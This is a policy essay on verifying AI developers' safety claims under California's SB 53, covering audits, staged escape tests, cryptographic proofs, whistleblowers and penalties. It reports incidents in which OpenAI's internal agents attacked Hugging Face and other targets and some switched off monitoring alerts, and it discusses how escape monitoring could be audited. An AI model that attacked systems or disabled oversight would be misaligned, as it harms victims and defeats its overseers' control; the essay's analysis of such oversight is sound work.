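5. The tester compares the result with the developer's claim, allowing for chance, and repeats the test when the model changes.

If a model is asked 400 questions it can't answer, a 4% guess rate means about 16 guesses and a 59% rate means about 236, a difference too large to be due to chance. Distinguishing 2% from 4.2% is harder because the counts are only about 8 and 17, so the tester would want more questions.

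### Why a claim about monitoring is harder to check

In its May framework, OpenAI wrote that its test environments "are continuously monitored". Nobody could check that by questioning ChatGPT. The claim also contains no number, so it could be true of a company whose monitoring misses half of what its agents do, or whose staff leave alerts unread for days.

An auditor with inside access could measure a more precise claim. Suppose a company states that its staff stop at least 95% of agents' escape attempts within an hour. The auditor stages 60 harmless escapes without warning the staff. If staff stop only 95% of attempts, the chance that they would stop all 60 is

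0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 0.05,

so a perfect result would be fairly strong evidence for the claim.

The audit's result would apply only to escapes like the staged ones. A capable agent might find a route that the auditor hadn't thought of, or switch off the alerts, as some of OpenAI's internal agents were able to do. The auditor would also need logs that the agents can't alter. An outsider can check a guessing rate in an afternoon without the company's knowledge, but this audit would need the company's cooperation and probably take weeks.

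### Auditing records and procedures

Unlike outsiders, an auditor inside a company can trace a published claim back to its evidence and read records of what managers knew when they approved the model. If a system card reports a rate of 2%, for example, the auditor can find the run that produced that figure, check whether the run took place before the release, count the other runs, and ask why the company published this one.

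Audits this thorough are still rare. Researchers who study audits of frontier AI companies have found that even the best outside assessments lack features that are standard in older industries, such as independent auditors who draw extensively on non-public information. They propose four levels of assurance, from a time-limited audit of a single system to continuous checks designed to withstand deception. METR and Redwood's study of the July attack came closer to a thorough audit, but OpenAI chose the period they examined.

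An audit of procedures can also approve a company that follows bad procedures. Since developers write their own frameworks, an auditor who checked only whether companies kept their promises would give the best marks to a company that had promised very little. Records also omit incidents that nobody noticed.

### Government testing before release

Government testers can use secret knowledge about weapons, and developers may trust them with a model without safeguards. Testing before release can also reveal a danger before anyone outside the company faces it. Under SB 53, giving a model to someone mainly to evaluate it doesn't count as deploying it, so a developer can do this before it publishes a transparency report. But the act doesn't require any government body to test models, or give one the right to.

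Testers usually have limited time and work in simulations. The UK AI Security Institute's test of the Astra models, for example, had no human defenders. Testing before release can also come too late. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were running on experimental models inside OpenAI, so testing could have prevented the attack only if it had happened before the company used the models itself.

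### Cryptographic proof

Cryptography could let a company prove that it ran a particular test on a particular model without showing anyone the model. It would work roughly like this:

1. The company computes a fingerprint of the model's weights, a short code that would change if any weight did, and publishes it.
2. A tester then sends the company a set of questions.
3. The company runs the model and publishes the answers with a "zero-knowledge proof", a piece of data showing that a model with that fingerprint gave those answers.
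4. Anyone can check the proof with a computer, but can't work out the weights from it.

Since the company publishes the fingerprint before it sees the questions, it can't train a special model to answer them. The main practical problem is that producing the proof takes far more computing than running the model. Another method needs less computing because it uses chips that sign a record of what they ran, but everyone has to trust the chipmaker and trust that nobody has tampered with the chips.

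Neither method shows whether the test was any good, so a company could prove that its model had passed an easy test. The proof also would not show that customers get the same model, unless the company supplied proofs with the model's answers to them.

### Reports from victims and other outsiders

Under SB 53, members of the public can report critical safety incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services. The office must review reports from developers, but it can decide whether to review those from the public.

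Victims may notice attacks that a developer has missed or kept quiet about. The California Attorney General alleges in his complaint that OpenAI and third parties have found attacks by OpenAI's agents similar to the one on Hugging Face. The targets he lists include public information websites and foreign government databases of health records. But a victim may not know whose model attacked it. Hugging Face didn't know at first. Some incidents also have no outside victim.

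SB 53's definition of a reportable incident also excludes many incidents. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that, according to the state, the Hugging Face attack fell below the act's reporting threshold. Most of the act's categories require death, injury or catastrophic harm. The remaining one covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if this shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

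Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a member of the California State Assembly, introduced AB 1 on December 7, 2026. The bill would give AI developers 24 hours to report a critical incident, instead of 15 days, and one hour if lives were at imminent risk. In *ASSURE Act AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act* (2026), published by her office, she says it is unclear whether any incident in the past year met the reporting threshold, and that much of what the public knows came from companies' voluntary reports.

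### Whistleblowers

Employees may know that a disclosure is false long before any auditor does. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) sets out the act's protections for "covered employees", whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. A developer may not punish them for reporting a violation of the act, or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, to the attorney general, a federal authority or a responsible manager. It also may not use a contract to prevent these reports.

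If a covered employee sues and shows that speaking up contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have dismissed the person anyway. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel, send anyone who uses it monthly updates on the investigation, and inform directors every quarter.

An engineer in another department who finds a false claim isn't a covered employee, though California's general whistleblower law may help. Legislators also removed contractors from the act's protection, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025). That could exclude some model testers. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, criticizes these late changes for narrowing who qualifies. Even with better protection, employees can report only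 what they know, and in July OpenAI's staff took days to find out what their agents had done.

### When the model changes after the test

The findings from all these methods can go out of date. After a test, the developer may retrain the model, change its standing instructions, loosen a filter or give it new tools. SB 53 requires a new transparency report for a "substantially modified" model, but developers decide what counts as substantial and explain how they decide in their own frameworks.

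A fingerprint of a model's weights would reveal retraining to anyone who could compare it with the weights in use. It would not reveal changes to the instructions and software around the model, which also affect its behavior. Outsiders can repeat a test of the public product every month at little cost. An auditor would have to return regularly or stay permanently to check claims about what happens inside the company.

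### Who would do the checking

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which experts prepared at Governor Newsom's request, described its approach as "trust but verify". The Carnegie Endowment's November 2026 guide builds on it. Singer and colleagues call SB 53 a critical first step. As further steps, they want California to strengthen its capacity to evaluate models, make sure the government receives enough information about serious incidents, and prepare for AI that fully automates AI research. They also argue that early decisions, including which companies the rules cover, how detailed frameworks must be, and how officials sort incident reports, will shape the state's approach for years.

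These are sensible priorities, but the guide gives SB 53 too much credit when it says the law empowers government bodies to verify companies' claims. The act lets officials receive reports and lets the attorney general sue. It doesn't give anyone the right to test a model, routinely inspect a company's records, or see the unredacted version of a published document without a legal fight. *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), from ARI, an advocacy group for AI regulation, warns that without a robust requirement for third-party verification, officials may enforce the act only in fairly egregious cases.

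California has since begun to regulate the auditors. StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026) reports that Newsom signed two laws on September 9. SB 813 creates a framework for independent organizations that assess AI models, and AB 1405 sets up a state registry of AI auditors, with standards for their independence and integrity. But the SB 813 scheme is voluntary, according to the Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney's *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, so a developer with something to hide can stay out of it. Illinois, by contrast, will require yearly audits from 2028, and Bauer-Kahan's bill would place state-assigned evaluators inside California's large developers.

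Cost is a weak objection to compulsory audits of the largest companies. An audit that took 20 specialists a year and cost $10 million would use 2% of revenue for a company just above SB 53's threshold of $500 million, and about two hours' revenue for OpenAI. The objection is stronger under Bauer-Kahan's bill, which counts a developer as large if it spends over $100 million a year on frontier AI research. The same audit could cost up to a tenth of that developer's research budget.

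A shortage of auditors is a more serious problem than their price. An early version of SB 53 would have delayed mandatory audits until 2030 to give what a California State Assembly analysis called a "nascent industry" time to grow. Legislators later dropped the requirement to satisfy opponents. Few people will train as AI auditors if no company has to hire one, so a fixed starting date, like the one in Illinois, seems a better response to the shortage than no date.

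Companies also have good reasons to protect trade secrets and their models. Thieves could steal the weights from any auditor who has a copy, and a detailed report on the weapons information a model can provide could help someone build a weapon. Auditors can reduce both risks by working at the company, leaving the weights there, and publishing only their conclusions. The public then has to trust the auditor's judgment, and the auditor has to rely partly on the company's equipment. A claim about the guessing rate doesn't require this trust, because outsiders can check it without access to any secrets.

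An auditor whom the developer chooses and pays has a reason to be lenient, as appliance laboratories do, even if the auditor owns no shares in the company. Having the state assign auditors, as in Bauer-Kahan's bill, would help more than a ban on owning shares. But the same few experts move between governments, companies and research groups. Of the people who wrote or advised on the Carnegie guide, one now works for the Office of Emergency Services, one for Anthropic and one for OpenAI, though this is not evidence that the guide is biased. An auditor who hopes to work for a developer next year may hesitate to criticize it. A waiting period between the two jobs would reduce that temptation, but it would also shrink an already small pool of auditors.

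### What a false disclosure costs

A large developer that breaks SB 53 faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity. The penalty applies to false statements, missing reports and failures to follow the developer's own framework, and only the attorney general can sue for it. SB 53 also prohibits smaller frontier developers from making false statements about catastrophic risk, but its penalty clause covers only large developers.

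A company can avoid breaking a promise in its framework by weakening the promise first. It can't keep a material change secret, though, because it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days.

Legislators originally set the maximum at $10 million. New York's bill at one stage allowed $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for repeated ones, according to CCIA, a technology industry group that objected to the difference from California. New York's law differed from California's on definitions, obligations and penalties, and New York quickly amended it, according to IAPP.

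General consumer protection law may be the stronger enforcement tool. California's suit against OpenAI relies on the state's laws against unfair competition and public nuisance, and Attorney General Rob Bonta is asking for court-ordered changes as well as money.

The unfair competition law caps penalties at $2,500 per violation, but courts decide how to count violations. If a court counted one violation for each of a million people who saw a misleading claim, the maximum penalty would be $2.5 billion. A judge might well consider that excessive, and the state would still have to prove that the claim was misleading.

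The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main federal consumer protection agency, is also investigating. In mid-October, it confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI in a probe it began that summer, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026). It reportedly asked for documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Axios' *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026) reports that the agency demanded testimony from Anthropic executives later that month, and that people at other AI companies received similar demands. Anthropic said the probe could bring significant costs and changes to how it designs its models.

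The FTC is using its long-standing power over unfair and deceptive practices, which isn't limited to catastrophic risks. Under this power, it generally can't fine a company for a first deception. It usually obtains an order and can seek fines if the company violates it, which is a little like the app stores' policy of asking for a correction first. The inquiries may still help with verification, because the FTC can subpoena internal records that outside testers can't see.

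A subpoena doesn't guarantee a full answer. The California Attorney General's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) announced a subpoena to OpenAI at the end of September. In the complaint, Bonta alleges that the company answered his subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. OpenAI says it has been transparent since the attack.

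### Thirteen minutes of revenue

OpenAI took in $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (2026). At that rate, SB 53's maximum penalty equals about 13 minutes of revenue. If a court agreed with the Midas Project that OpenAI had broken the act three times, and imposed the maximum each time, the total would equal about 40 minutes of revenue.

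The condition that Kesler and colleagues applied to app developers also applies to AI companies. Misreporting is worthwhile for a company when the gain *G* exceeds *p* × (*F* + *L*), where *p* is now the chance that someone detects and proves the falsehood, *F* is the fine, and *L* is everything else the company loses.

Suppose that a developer with OpenAI's revenue could release a model a week earlier by hiding a bad test result, and that the new model would raise its revenue by 5% during that week. A week's revenue is about $760 million, so *G* is about $38 million. (This is an upper limit, because serving more customers also costs money.) The loss needed to deter the company depends on how easily someone could prove the claim false. The chances in this table are invented:

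| False claim | Chance of proof | Loss needed to deter (*F* + *L*) |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing rate of the public product | 90% | $42 million |
| Test results, with a yearly audit | 25% | $152 million |
| Internal monitoring, without an audit | 5% | $760 million |

A $1 million fine makes little difference in any of these rows, so deterrence depends almost entirely on *L*. *L* could be large, because a company caught lying about safety might lose business customers, investors and staff, and its own documents could help people who sue it for damages. But companies also know that ChatGPT lost few of its daily users in the week of the Pentagon controversy.

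SB 53's exception for reasonable statements made in good faith lowers *p* further, because the state may have to show that the company was wrong and should have known better. Better access for auditors would raise *p*. In the example, a yearly audit that raised the chance of proof from 5% to 25% would reduce the loss needed to a fifth of its original size, and introducing such an audit may be easier than multiplying the fine by five.

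### Would heavy penalties make developers disclose less?

Large penalties for false claims would probably make disclosures vaguer if they applied only to what companies chose to say. Suppose a company is 98% sure that a precise claim about its monitoring is true. With a $1 million fine, publishing the claim has an expected cost of at most $20,000. With a $500 million fine, the expected cost could reach $10 million, and the company's lawyers would suggest a vaguer claim, such as that it monitors its systems "appropriately".

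Enforcement is most likely to discourage voluntary incident reports. Bonta cites OpenAI's own account of when it learned of the Hugging Face attack as evidence of poor monitoring in his complaint. He has good reason to, but other companies may decide to publish less after their next incident.

SB 53 sets the same $1 million maximum penalty for a missing document as for a false one, but a vague document can still comply with the act. A fixed list of required figures would prevent this. If every developer had to publish its guessing rate under stated conditions, or the share of staged escapes that its staff stopped, omitting the figure would be a violation that anyone could see.

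Heavy penalties for omissions can encourage companies to disclose too much. Some Android developers say they collect data that they don't, because Google punishes only omissions. An AI company could similarly hide an important warning among hundreds of trivial ones. Requiring a short list of figures would make that harder.

Regulators could fine companies much less for errors they report themselves. If a company could avoid a heavy fine only by correcting its disclosure before anyone else found the error, it would have a reason to keep checking its claims after publishing them.
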